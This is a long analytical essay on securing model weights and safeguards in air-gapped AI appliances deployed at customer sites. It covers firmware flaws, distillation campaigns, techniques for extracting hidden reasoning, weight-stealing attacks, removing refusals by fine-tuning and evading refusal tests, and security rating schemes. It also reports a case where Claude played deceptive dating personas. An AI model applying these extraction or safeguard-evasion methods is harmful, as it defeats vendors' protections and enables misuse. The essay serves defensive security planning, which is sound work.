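All these procedures assume that people can log in only with the rights they were given. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that broke this assumption in MegaRAC, AMI's software for running the BMCs of many servers. An attacker who could reach the BMC over the network could get full administrative access without a password, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

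The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10 and affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*. AMI had released its patches in March. On June 25 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to fix the flaw or stop using the product.

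A BMC is also a good place to hide malware. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that a BMC has its own storage and operating system, so reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its drives leaves the BMC untouched. iLOBleed, an implant found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place.

A vendor that takes over a customer's existing server may inherit a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC). When Google's technician replaces the Linux system on a Dell machine, for example, that alone would not remove anything the customer had hidden in the BMC. The vendor would have to verify the BMC's firmware without relying on the BMC's own report.

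Control of the BMC does not by itself reveal weights inside a confidential virtual machine. It might reveal them on a server without that protection. Moore cites 2019 work in which researchers read a server's main memory through HPE and Dell controllers. Even with confidential computing, the BMC can help an attacker start a modified operating system, a step the TEE.fail attack required.

An air-gapped appliance needs prompt patches, though people often assume they can wait because nobody can attack the machine from the internet. The most likely attacker is already inside the air gap and can study a published patch to find the flaw in a machine that hasn't installed it.

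Suppose the ministry installs updates every 13 weeks, and a patch is equally likely to appear at any time. The average wait is six and a half weeks. The ministry would meet a three-week deadline only for patches that appear in the last three weeks of the cycle, about 23 percent (3 ÷ 13). This estimate is optimistic because it leaves no time for AMI's fix to pass through the server's manufacturer and the model vendor before anyone puts it on a drive.

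### New cases in 2026

Researchers found more such flaws in 2026. In April, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Products* (2026) warned that remote attackers could bypass the login on Cisco's management controller. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

In August, HD Moore of the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from several manufacturers. He scanned over 120,000 BMCs inside company networks and found at least one critical vulnerability in 29 percent of them, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell's iDRAC among the affected products. The server Google certifies for connected Gemini is a Dell model, but runZero had not yet published the details, so it is unclear whether these flaws would matter on that server.

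Moore's slides also show heavy use of language models, which processed 38 billion tokens for the project in a month. He is a veteran of the field, so a hospital technician might not be able to do the same, but a ministry with a few capable engineers can now search its own rack for flaws much faster than before.

A less severe flaw may matter more to a model vendor. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a bug, found by the cloud company CoreWeave, that could let someone with administrator privileges permanently compromise the BMC. Its severity score was only 7.2, partly because an attacker needs those privileges first. That score makes sense when administrators work for the machine's owner and nothing on the machine must be kept secret from that owner. But a customer who had the BMC password before handing the server to a vendor would already have had the necessary privileges.

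The firmware below the operating system was vulnerable too. In October, an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) described a bug in code that most server manufacturers use. Secure Boot is supposed to block unapproved software at startup, but the bug let an attacker run a program before it took effect. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported that AI models at Google and Anthropic had independently found the bug, which dated from 2008. In early December there were no known attacks, but most servers still lacked fixed firmware.

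The attack works only on a machine that is starting up over a network. In a company, an intruder may have to wait for a restart, but the ministry can restart the rack whenever it likes. A vendor can prevent the attack by turning off network startup or confining it to cables inside the enclosure.

Cisco also disclosed a way to bypass Secure Boot on its servers and said only an update would fix it. Sarvepalli, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, lists AMI's firmware as affected by a similar problem.

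runZero recommends putting BMCs on a dedicated management network that can be reached only from trusted addresses. In a sealed appliance, that network should stay inside the enclosure, because the customer can plug into any cable that leaves it. Closing the management port may not be enough, since some BMCs share the server's ordinary network connection.

### The customer's objection

The vendor seems safest when the customer has no administrator rights, but a customer has good reasons to refuse this. The ministry's most sensitive building would contain a machine that outsiders could change but the ministry could not inspect. If the vendor's technician installed software that recorded the analysts' questions, the ministry might never find out.

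The vendor may also answer to a foreign government. That government could order it to withhold a security fix or recall its staff, or the vendor could go bankrupt. A hospital that had rebuilt its work around the model would then depend on a rack that nobody was allowed to repair. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* that some customers worry that dependence on foreign infrastructure providers could expose critical services.

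Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version. This reassures customers that their service will continue, but a vendor can still withhold updates and new models or let a key expire. The more effective these measures are, the more customers have to fear from a political dispute.

The ministry and the vendor need different rights. The ministry needs to switch the machine off, control who uses it, export its own data and watch all traffic in and out. None of this requires access to the weights. The vendor needs to control which programs can decrypt the weights, which it can do without reading the ministry's documents. Updates and repairs are harder, because anyone who can change the software might threaten both the weights and the documents.

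### Partners, shared approval and readable code

In Europe, a common compromise is to let a local company operate the system. In Luxembourg, Google provides the hardware and software, and LuxConnect provides the data centers. Telindus, a brand of the telecommunications company Proximus, installs, maintains and updates the system, according to Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. In Germany, Arvato Systems describes itself as one of only two managed providers of Google's distributed cloud and offers to run it on the customer's premises. In a related arrangement in France, S3NS, a standalone French company, operates a dedicated cloud region with Thales, according to Google's *Sovereign Cloud*.

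A partner can keep the service going for a while if Google withdraws, although it cannot write updates for Google's software. It also risks its business if it helps a customer copy the model. But the partner's employees are usually subject to the customer's national law, so they are much better protection against a dishonest hospital than against the state.

Another option is to require both sides to sign each change, and have the rack check both signatures. This stops the ministry from installing a program that copies the weights and the vendor from installing one that copies the questions, but it also lets either side block an urgent repair. If each side is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, a change has to wait about 9.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²).

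Adding a third party and requiring any two of three signatures reduces this to about 0.7 percent:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

The ministry could then install whatever it wanted by winning over only the third party, and if that party is a local company, the state may be able to compel it. A better rule sets different requirements for different actions. Either side could switch the machine off alone, and any two parties could approve an ordinary repair, but a change to the list of programs that can decrypt the weights would always need the vendor's signature.

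The customer can also ask to read the code it is not allowed to change. Sambi says Google builds its air-gapped system with open-source components, and Google supplies copies of the source for some of the third-party parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a reproducible build for the loader, and a vendor could extend this to everything except the weights.

Code that anyone can inspect still needs competent people to inspect it. OpenBMC, an openly readable version of the management controller's software, had critical flaws that let attackers bypass its login and gain higher privileges. *Lights Out*, a runZero blog post by todb (2026), disclosed the flaws in September.

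## What a customer can take through normal use

Even if the ministry never opens its rack and its administrators cannot reach the weights, it can still question the model and keep every answer. With enough answers, it can train its own model to behave like the one in the rack.

### Training on the answers

This technique is called distillation. Someone puts many questions to a capable "teacher" model, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to write the same ones. For each token in a recorded answer, the training program looks up the probability p that the student gave to that token and calculates a penalty:

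penalty = −log(p)

In distillation, a program trains a student model to predict the tokens that a teacher model produced. Each token adds a penalty, which is 4.6 if the student gave it a 1 percent chance and 0.1 if the student gave it a 90 percent chance. The program adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty. It doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the two models can have different architectures. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A customer who distills a model without permission usually breaks the contract, but the appliance's casing will show no sign of it.

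A rack can supply a great deal of training material. If it produces 10,000 tokens a second, a full day yields:

10,000 × 86,400 = 864 million tokens

That output is about 3.5 gigabytes of plain text, which fits on a USB stick. The ministry could generate 504 million tokens a night without disturbing its analysts by running the appliance during the 14 hours when it would otherwise be idle. On an air-gapped site, the vendor would see none of this.

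The ministry also needs a student model to start from, which could be one with public weights, and computers to train it on. A hospital would probably not bother to train a student. How good the student becomes depends partly on the number of answers collected and the computing power available, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

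### Campaigns against Claude

The best-documented cases come from a publicly available AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, to guide the training of its own model, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

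By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The same month, a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024.

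The ministry's rack produces a billion tokens in about 28 hours. If an exchange takes 2,000 tokens, the rack can complete 432,000 exchanges a day. It would match the 16 million exchanges in 37 days and Alibaba's 151 million in just under a year, with no need for fraudulent accounts.

### How much ability the student gains

The companies' own tests suggest that the most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's results for student models, which were trained on output from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries of the reasoning. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much of either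 result came from Opus 4.8.

O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found a similar gap in coding and defensive security work. Student models given the exact reasoning beat those given high-level summaries, even after some further training.

For this reason, vendors hide the full reasoning and return a summary. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that summaries protect much less than they seem to. They gave the summaries and final answers to a weak model, which filled in plausible reasoning between them. They trained a student on the result, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems with checkable answers and the training program reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The student improved about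 as much as one that had seen the full reasoning.

The proposed explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more often on the first attempt. The reconstructed reasoning doesn't have to match the original, as long as it gives the student a useful start.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, but the experiments differ a lot. The Oxford-led group combined the two stages only on models of up to 3 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, while OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning on longer practical tasks. A vendor should probably assume that summaries increase the computing power needed for copying, which might not matter to a ministry that has plenty of it.

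A student model can also learn more than its training material covers. Anthropic reports that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges contain little about either subject, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. The finding is plausible because general reasoning helps with nearly every task, though Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger, since it sells the model that others are copying and campaigns for export controls on chips.

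### Getting at the hidden reasoning

Several of the labs found ways to recover the full reasoning. Claude's interface returned a coded reference instead of the full reasoning, which let the service look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. OpenAI described a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or entered a database.

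One lab sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, and the lab built a larger attack on the few that worked. A public service can ban accounts for this, but in an air-gapped room the ministry could try tricks for months with no consequence beyond error messages.

Vendors fix these weaknesses. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting protected reasoning fell from 54.0 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a rack delivered with the older model would remain vulnerable until somebody brought an update. Even at 0.2 percent, 432,000 attempts a day would yield 864 successes if the ministry's methods worked as well as those in the test.

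### Which defenses work offline

Anthropic's newer methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Only some of the methods that companies use on public services, or that the three agencies recommend, would work in the ministry:

| Defense on a public service | In an air-gapped rack |
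|---|---|
| Linking accounts by internet address, payment details and timing | No use: the vendor already knows the customer, who creates all the accounts |
| Identity checks and bans | The rack can lock an account, but the customer can open another |
| Classifiers, programs that recognize extraction attempts | Work, but know only the tricks that the vendor knew at the last update |
| Hiding the reasoning and blocking edits to earlier messages | Work, if readable reasoning never leaves the enclosure |
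| Tighter limits after repeated attempts | Work, if the customer cannot reset the counter |
| Charging for blocked requests | Little use if the customer has paid for the whole rack |
| Degrading answers to suspected distillers | Works technically, but at a cost to honest users |
| Sharing warning signs with other companies | Lost |

Distillation might be easier to detect in the rack than on the public service. Anthropic describes its signs as huge volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content that is valuable for training. On the public service, attackers hide these signs by spreading requests over thousands of accounts and mixing them with other customers' traffic. A monitor in the rack can check every request the ministry makes, but it can't send an alert to anyone.

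The agencies' advice to alter answers subtly is especially problematic for a defense customer, because if the rack misclassified a legitimate project as distillation, an analyst would get worse intelligence without knowing it. The method also may not work. Javaheri and colleagues tested a version that deliberately makes the teacher's output less useful for training. When it reduced the teacher's performance by 10 or 30 percent, students nearly caught up after reinforcement learning. Lasting damage to the student required an 86 percent reduction, which would make the teacher unsellable.

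### Recovering weights through the interface

Besides copying a model's behavior through distillation, a customer can recover some of its weights through the interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20.

The final layer turns a model's internal state h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

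scores = W h

The vocabulary has many more tokens than h has numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Suppose h has two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens with scores a, b and a + b. The third score is always the sum of the first two. Someone who sees only the scores will notice this after a few questions and conclude that they are computed from two hidden numbers.

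With a real model, the attacker collects more lists of scores than h has numbers and calculates how many are independent, which gives the size of h. The same calculation gives W, but does not show which of many equivalent arrangements of the hidden numbers the model uses. Interfaces of the time returned only a few probabilities, but they let users raise the score of any token, so an attacker could work out the full list of scores.

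Carlini and colleagues found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

That attack stole real weights, but only a small part of the model. In a trillion-parameter model with a hidden size of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000, the final layer would hold 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3 percent of the total. The layers before it are much harder to separate. An appliance vendor can avoid the attack by returning only text, though some of the customer's developers will want the probabilities to judge the model's confidence.

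Later work has mostly targeted models' behavior and hidden reasoning. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) concerns the theft of commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for use in search. A chatbot's vendor can hide such numbers, but an embedding model's vendor has to return them for the model to be useful. Javaheri and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that feeds a capable model's encrypted reasoning to a cheaper model from the same family, which outputs the original reasoning word for word. Neither approach yields the weights of a large language model.

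### Timing, power and emissions

A closed case also leaks some information. The ministry's network records when each token arrives, its meter records how much electricity the rack uses, and faint radio emissions may escape through the vents.

A customer can roughly estimate the model's size from how fast it produces tokens. For each token, the GPUs have to read every weight they use once. Eight H200s can read 8 × 4.8 = 38.4 terabytes a second. If a user alone on the server gets 200 tokens a second, the GPUs can read at most 38.4 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.19 terabytes per token. At 8 bits a weight, that is at most about 190 billion weights. This limit is too low if the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, as many systems do to save time. A competitor would like to know the figure, but it would not help much in building a copy.

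Researchers have extracted the weights of small neural networks on simple chips by recording power use or electromagnetic emissions. The attacker guesses the value of one weight, predicts how the signal should change with different inputs, and checks the prediction against the recordings. This works because a simple chip does one multiplication after another. A GPU does many thousands at once, so the signal from any one of them is obscured by noise from the others. With 10,000 unrelated multiplications at a time, the attacker needs about 10,000 times as many recordings.

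An attacker can use the same recordings to recover many weights, so that number alone doesn't rule the attack out. But the rack's power supplies smooth out fast changes in power draw before they reach the ministry's meter, and the GPUs usually process several users' questions together. A probe right next to the chip would get a cleaner signal, which is another reason for the enclosure to cover the GPUs. The published attacks on small networks are still very far from recovering a trillion weights spread over eight GPUs.

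### Safeguards in the rack and outside it

The ministry could also use the model for something the vendor forbids. On the day of delivery, the model refuses the same requests as the public service, because its refusal training is in the weights and the vendor can install the same filters on the rack. However, the people who monitor use of the public service don't monitor use of the rack.

Their absence matters most for misuse that looks harmless one exchange at a time. In April 2026 Anthropic found a studio in China that had used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who were meant to believe the personas were real. The instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, and Claude went along in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Nothing in a single conversation showed that the users were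 being deceived for money, so a filter inside a sealed appliance would have let it through too.

Some research is hard to judge from its content alone. Anthropic describes two projects on venoms and toxins that could have led to painkillers or to weapons. Its biology filter let most of the work through by design, because blocking all such work would also block useful medical research. Anthropic concluded that for these subjects a vendor also needs to know who the user is and keep enough data to notice misuse later.

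A vendor can vet the buyer of an appliance fairly well. It knows the institution, can investigate it before the sale and can refuse to deliver, which is more than it can do with an anonymous account. However, it doesn't know the individual analysts and can't tell if the institution's purposes change. If the appliance is air-gapped, the vendor also can't monitor how the model is used unless the customer agrees to keep logs and share them.

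Fixes also take longer to reach a sealed appliance. Anthropic has banned some distillers within two hours of their first attack, according to 许. In the ministry, a new filter has to wait for the next update, as a security patch does, and longer if the ministry prefers the old filter. Attackers on public services look for models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, gave up on extracting the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model. An air-gapped customer already has an aging model on site, though its weaker abilities also limit the harm.

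### The right to fine-tune

Many customers want to train the model further on their own documents so it learns their vocabulary and procedures. A vendor can allow this without revealing the weights. The customer submits examples, the training runs inside the enclosure, and the changes stay there.

A customer who can train the model can also remove its refusals. Research cited by Gekker and colleagues found that a fairly small number of examples can be enough. Training may also help with distillation, because the customer could train the model to include its reasoning in its answers and would then no longer need tricks to extract it.

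The vendor could have the rack screen the fine-tuning examples and test each new version with a set of forbidden requests before putting it into service. A customer that can guess the test requests can get around the test by training the model to refuse them and answer other forbidden requests. The filters outside the weights offer better protection because fine-tuning doesn't change them, but they have to recognize harmful material in a classified vocabulary that the vendor has never seen. A vendor worried about misuse would do best to withhold the right to fine-tune, or to offer a model that looks things up in the customer's documents instead.

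### Local limits and logs

A counter inside the enclosure can slow distillation by limiting daily output, without anyone reading the questions. If 1,000 analysts each ask 50 questions a day and get 1,000 tokens back per question, they need 50 million tokens a day, about 6 percent of what the rack can produce. With a limit of 100 million tokens a day, the 16 million exchanges described earlier would take 320 days instead of 37, even if the whole limit went to distillation and the analysts used none of it.

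The ministry would object to a usage limit because it has paid for the whole rack. It might also want to run AI agents, programs that do long tasks on their own and can use far more tokens than a person asking questions. A limit high enough for agents would also allow plenty of tokens for distillation.

Reviewing logs could catch both distillation and misuse, but nobody can read them all. At 250 words a minute for eight hours, a reviewer reads about 160,000 tokens a day, or one in every 5,400 that the rack can produce. Software would have to pick out the suspicious logs.

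Customers with secret data have a better reason to resist sharing their traffic with the vendor. The questions a defense ministry's analysts ask show what the ministry knows and what it is trying to find out. Anthropic's report illustrates what a vendor can learn from reading traffic. Some Chinese labs had secretly passed their customers' requests on to Claude, and in those requests Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and camera footage of a person under surveillance in Chengdu. It also wrote that researchers' slips can give valuable insight into foreign states' programs. A defense ministry is unlikely to give such material to a foreign company, even after a six-month delay.

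The vendor could collect only totals. The rack would count tokens, blocked requests and repetitive prompts, and the technician would take away a signed page of these counts after the ministry had checked it. The counts would probably expose a large distillation campaign, but they would be of little use for detecting misuse, since a single dangerous question is counted like any other. Detecting misuse requires someone to read some of the questions, and the ministry would probably accept only its own staff or people with its clearance.

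## Rating the protection against different customers

After designing the enclosure, the keys and the logs, a vendor still has to decide whether to ship the rack to a particular buyer. Two published scales can help. RAND's scale grades an organization by the attackers it can stop, and a European certification method grades a device by the effort needed to break it. Both need some adjustment when the attacker is the customer.

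### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and assigns each class a security level (SL). A higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
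| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A dishonest technician at a hospital belongs in the SL3 row, and so does a company that has its own engineers attack the server rack. A defense ministry could belong in either of the last two rows.

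RAND asked experts how likely a single operation of each size would be to succeed at 38 kinds of attack, and converted the answers to scores. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80 percent. The scores below are RAND's for four of these attacks:

| Attack | SL1 attacker | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting physical access to a sensitive system | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
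| Breaking the physical protection of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A customer can skip the first row because the machine is already in its building. The second row still applies, and its scores are much lower, so a good enclosure adds a lot of protection. But the experts were rating devices such as HSMs and smartcards, and an ordinary server is easier to open. The bribery row also applies differently to an appliance. If nobody on the customer's staff can read the weights, a thief who bribes one of them can reach the box but might need to bribe the vendor's technician to get inside it.

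RAND considered on-premises deployment as one of five settings, but most of its physical measures assume that the guards are loyal to the model's owner. SL2 requires guards and a visitor log. SL3 adds at least two locked or staffed entrances on every route to the machines, and frequent sweeps for intruders. SL5 requires armed guards and regular inspections of every device for drill holes and replaced cables. A ministry could meet these requirements more easily than most AI companies, but that would not protect the vendor from the ministry itself. RAND does warn that weights are significantly harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services operate against organizations inside that country.

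RAND's most useful requirement for judging an appliance is the number of independent layers of protection. A layer counts only if it should hold after all the others have failed. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A sealed rack may have several layers against an administrator at a keyboard but only one, the enclosure, against an engineer with tools, because chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats confidential computing is meant to stop. By that count, even a well-built rack on current processors falls short of SL3 against the institution that houses it.

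### What RAND asks of confidential computing

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step in protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND includes it at SL4, with three conditions:

- It must protect against physical attacks, which RAND noted that the GPU versions of the time did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the protected area and never leave it.
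- The protected area must run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else.

A vendor can meet the third condition with a small, carefully reviewed loader. The second is harder to meet because, in the usual design, a key manager outside the protected area sends the key in. A server that anyone can open still can't meet the first.

SL4 also limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for example to 5 percent of their size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a terabyte of weights. The 1,000 analysts in the earlier example together receive about 200 megabytes of text a day, or 73 gigabytes a year, so ordinary use would exceed the limit. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

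At SL5, RAND describes a device very close to an ideal sealed appliance. It is an HSM built for machine learning that holds both the weights and their key, performs only inference and restricted fine-tuning, and sits in a tamperproof enclosure. RAND expected on-premises deployments at this level to use such devices, but knew of none that existed. It says the enclosure should meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, since that standard stops at Level 4.

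### Later work on the levels

RAND's June 2024 revision made only small corrections and additions. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same approach to the methods behind a model, with five levels of their own. A lab can protect these methods mainly by dividing the knowledge among the people who need it. That doesn't help once a customer's rack holds a complete model and the program that runs it.

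A non-profit task force is the main developer of SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe in a preliminary draft what a lab would have to build. They want accelerators that protect the weights even if someone controls the host computer or physically attacks the chip, with tamper protection around both the computing cores and the memory. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell still depends on the main processor for memory isolation. Because such features take years to develop, they urge labs to approach chip makers now so that SL5 can be available by 2028 or 2029.

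### Scoring an attack with the European method

Products such as HSMs and payment terminals can get a European security certificate, for which a laboratory scores the easiest attack it can find. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the scoring rules. Evaluators score each attack in two phases. Identification is inventing the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation is repeating it on another device using the inventor's instructions. The total for both phases is the attack potential, and a higher total means a more secure device.

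| Factor | Identification points | Exploitation points |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month / longer | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 7 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 1 / 2 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the target: public / restricted / sensitive | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 |
| Device needed: non-functional / functional / fully operational | 1 / 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 4 |
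| Equipment: none / standard / specialized / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Access without detection: unlimited / under an hour / under a day / a week or more | 0 / 1 / 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 |

A device that scores below 14 points gets no rating. A device counts as resisting attackers of basic potential from 14 points, enhanced-basic from 16, moderate from 25 and high from 35.

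TEE.fail, the attack that reads DDR5 memory traffic, is a good example. The target is an ordinary server without a special enclosure, and the asset is the server's attestation key. No certification body has published a score for this attack, so the scoring choices that follow are open to argument.

Inventing the attack presumably took experts more than a month (5 points for time and 2 for expertise). They needed a working server (2) and a logic analyzer, which counts as specialized equipment (3). The technical information was public. To repeat the attack, someone with moderate skill (1) needs similar equipment (4) and the actual machine the vendor approved (4). According to published accounts, the attack itself takes minutes; *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, gives about 15. Opening the server, fitting the board and restarting with altered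 software would take longer, so the time score is 2, for up to a day.

The remaining factor is access. A bank employee has to do all this without a colleague noticing, which adds 3 points. Sakurai observes that a guarded data center resists interposers better because someone has to install them on the machine. The ministry owns the room, so access adds no points in its case.

| Factor | Bank employee | Ministry | Ministry that has practiced | The same, after publication |
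|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Expertise | 2 + 1 | 2 + 1 | 2 + 1 | 0 + 1 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Devices | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Access | 0 + 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **23** | **22** | **15** |
| **Resists attackers of** | Moderate potential | Enhanced-basic | Enhanced-basic | Basic |

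The customer's ownership of the server is enough to lower its protection rating by one band. Practicing on a second server subtracts 2 points if it cuts the attack to under an hour, but needing another device adds 1 back, because the method counts every extra sample as an obstacle. This makes sense for a thief who has to buy servers, but much less sense for a ministry that already has many.

Publishing an attack makes the biggest difference to the score. Once a certification body decides that an attack is established, evaluators can no longer award points for the time and expertise that went into inventing it, and the same server's score falls from 22 to 15.

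A good enclosure could raise the score a great deal. Suppose getting through it takes experts in several fields, bespoke tools and up to a month in each phase. Even against a ministry with a practice machine, it would score 7 for time, 11 for expertise, 7 for devices and 11 for equipment. The total of 36 is in the highest band. If someone then published the method, the total would drop to 28. A vendor should therefore ask when a certificate's score was last checked, especially for a rack that will stay on site for years.

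The method doesn't cover the attacks on AMD processors that need no physical access, because ENISA has yet to add guidance on scoring software attacks. The 2025 version was not yet legally binding when ENISA published it. The points measure only how hard an attack is, so they can't show whether anyone would attempt it.

### Does the theft pay?

A customer weighing a theft can compare the expected gain with the expected cost:

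expected gain = p × V − C − q × L

Here p is the chance that the attack works, V is what the weights are worth to the thief by the time he has them, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of being caught, and L is the loss if that happens. Since models age, we assume V halves every six months.

The figures below are invented, except for the chances of success, which follow RAND's scores for breaking hardware protection. The bank gets a 20 percent chance, the top of the range for an SL3 attacker, and the state gets 30 percent, the middle of the range for an SL4 attacker.

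| | Bank | State |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the weights when new | $20 million in license fees avoided | $1.6 billion |
| Time the attack takes | 6 months | 12 months |
| Value by then (V) | $10 million | $400 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of the attack (C) | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Chance of being caught (q) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if caught (L) | $200 million | $50 million |
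| **Expected gain** | **−$18.5 million** | **+$105 million** |

The penalty should deter the bank even if the attack were certain to work, because the bank would still expect to lose $10.5 million. The theft becomes profitable only if the chance of being caught falls below 0.75 percent. A vendor selling to banks should therefore spend on detection, such as fingerprinted copies, audit rights and rewards for whistleblowers, before it buys a thicker mesh. The chance of being caught could be very low if the bank ran its copy on a closed network, but many employees would have to keep quiet about it, perhaps for years.

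The penalty hardly matters to the state. If it were ten times larger, the expected gain would still be $60 million. If the attack cost ten times as much, the expected gain would fall to $15 million, and the attack probably costs less than it appears to. RAND warns against judging security by the cost of an attack, because a state that already has the tools and trained people pays little to use them again.

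Whether the theft pays for the state depends on the chance of success and the value of the model. It stops paying if the chance falls below 3.75 percent, which would be hard for any enclosure to achieve. It also stops paying if the attack takes 30 months, because the weights would then be worth only $50 million. The easiest change for the vendor is to send a less valuable model. If the model were worth a tenth as much, the state would expect to lose $3 million on the attack.

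The calculation leaves out the harm the theft does to everyone else. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the halving of V is a poor guide to whether the vendor should take the risk, because the danger does not shrink as the price falls.

### The laboratories' commitments

The labs' published safety policies put some limits on this choice. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. RAND describes such policies as commitments to match a model's protection to its capabilities, often by naming the attackers who must not be able to steal it. RAND found that, as of mid-2024, the policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and it proposed its security levels partly to fill that gap.

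Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but it does not bind any of the three companies. Thiergart and colleagues say that being named as a contributor does not necessarily mean endorsing the draft, and that they aim to give labs the option of reaching SL5 within six months of choosing to.

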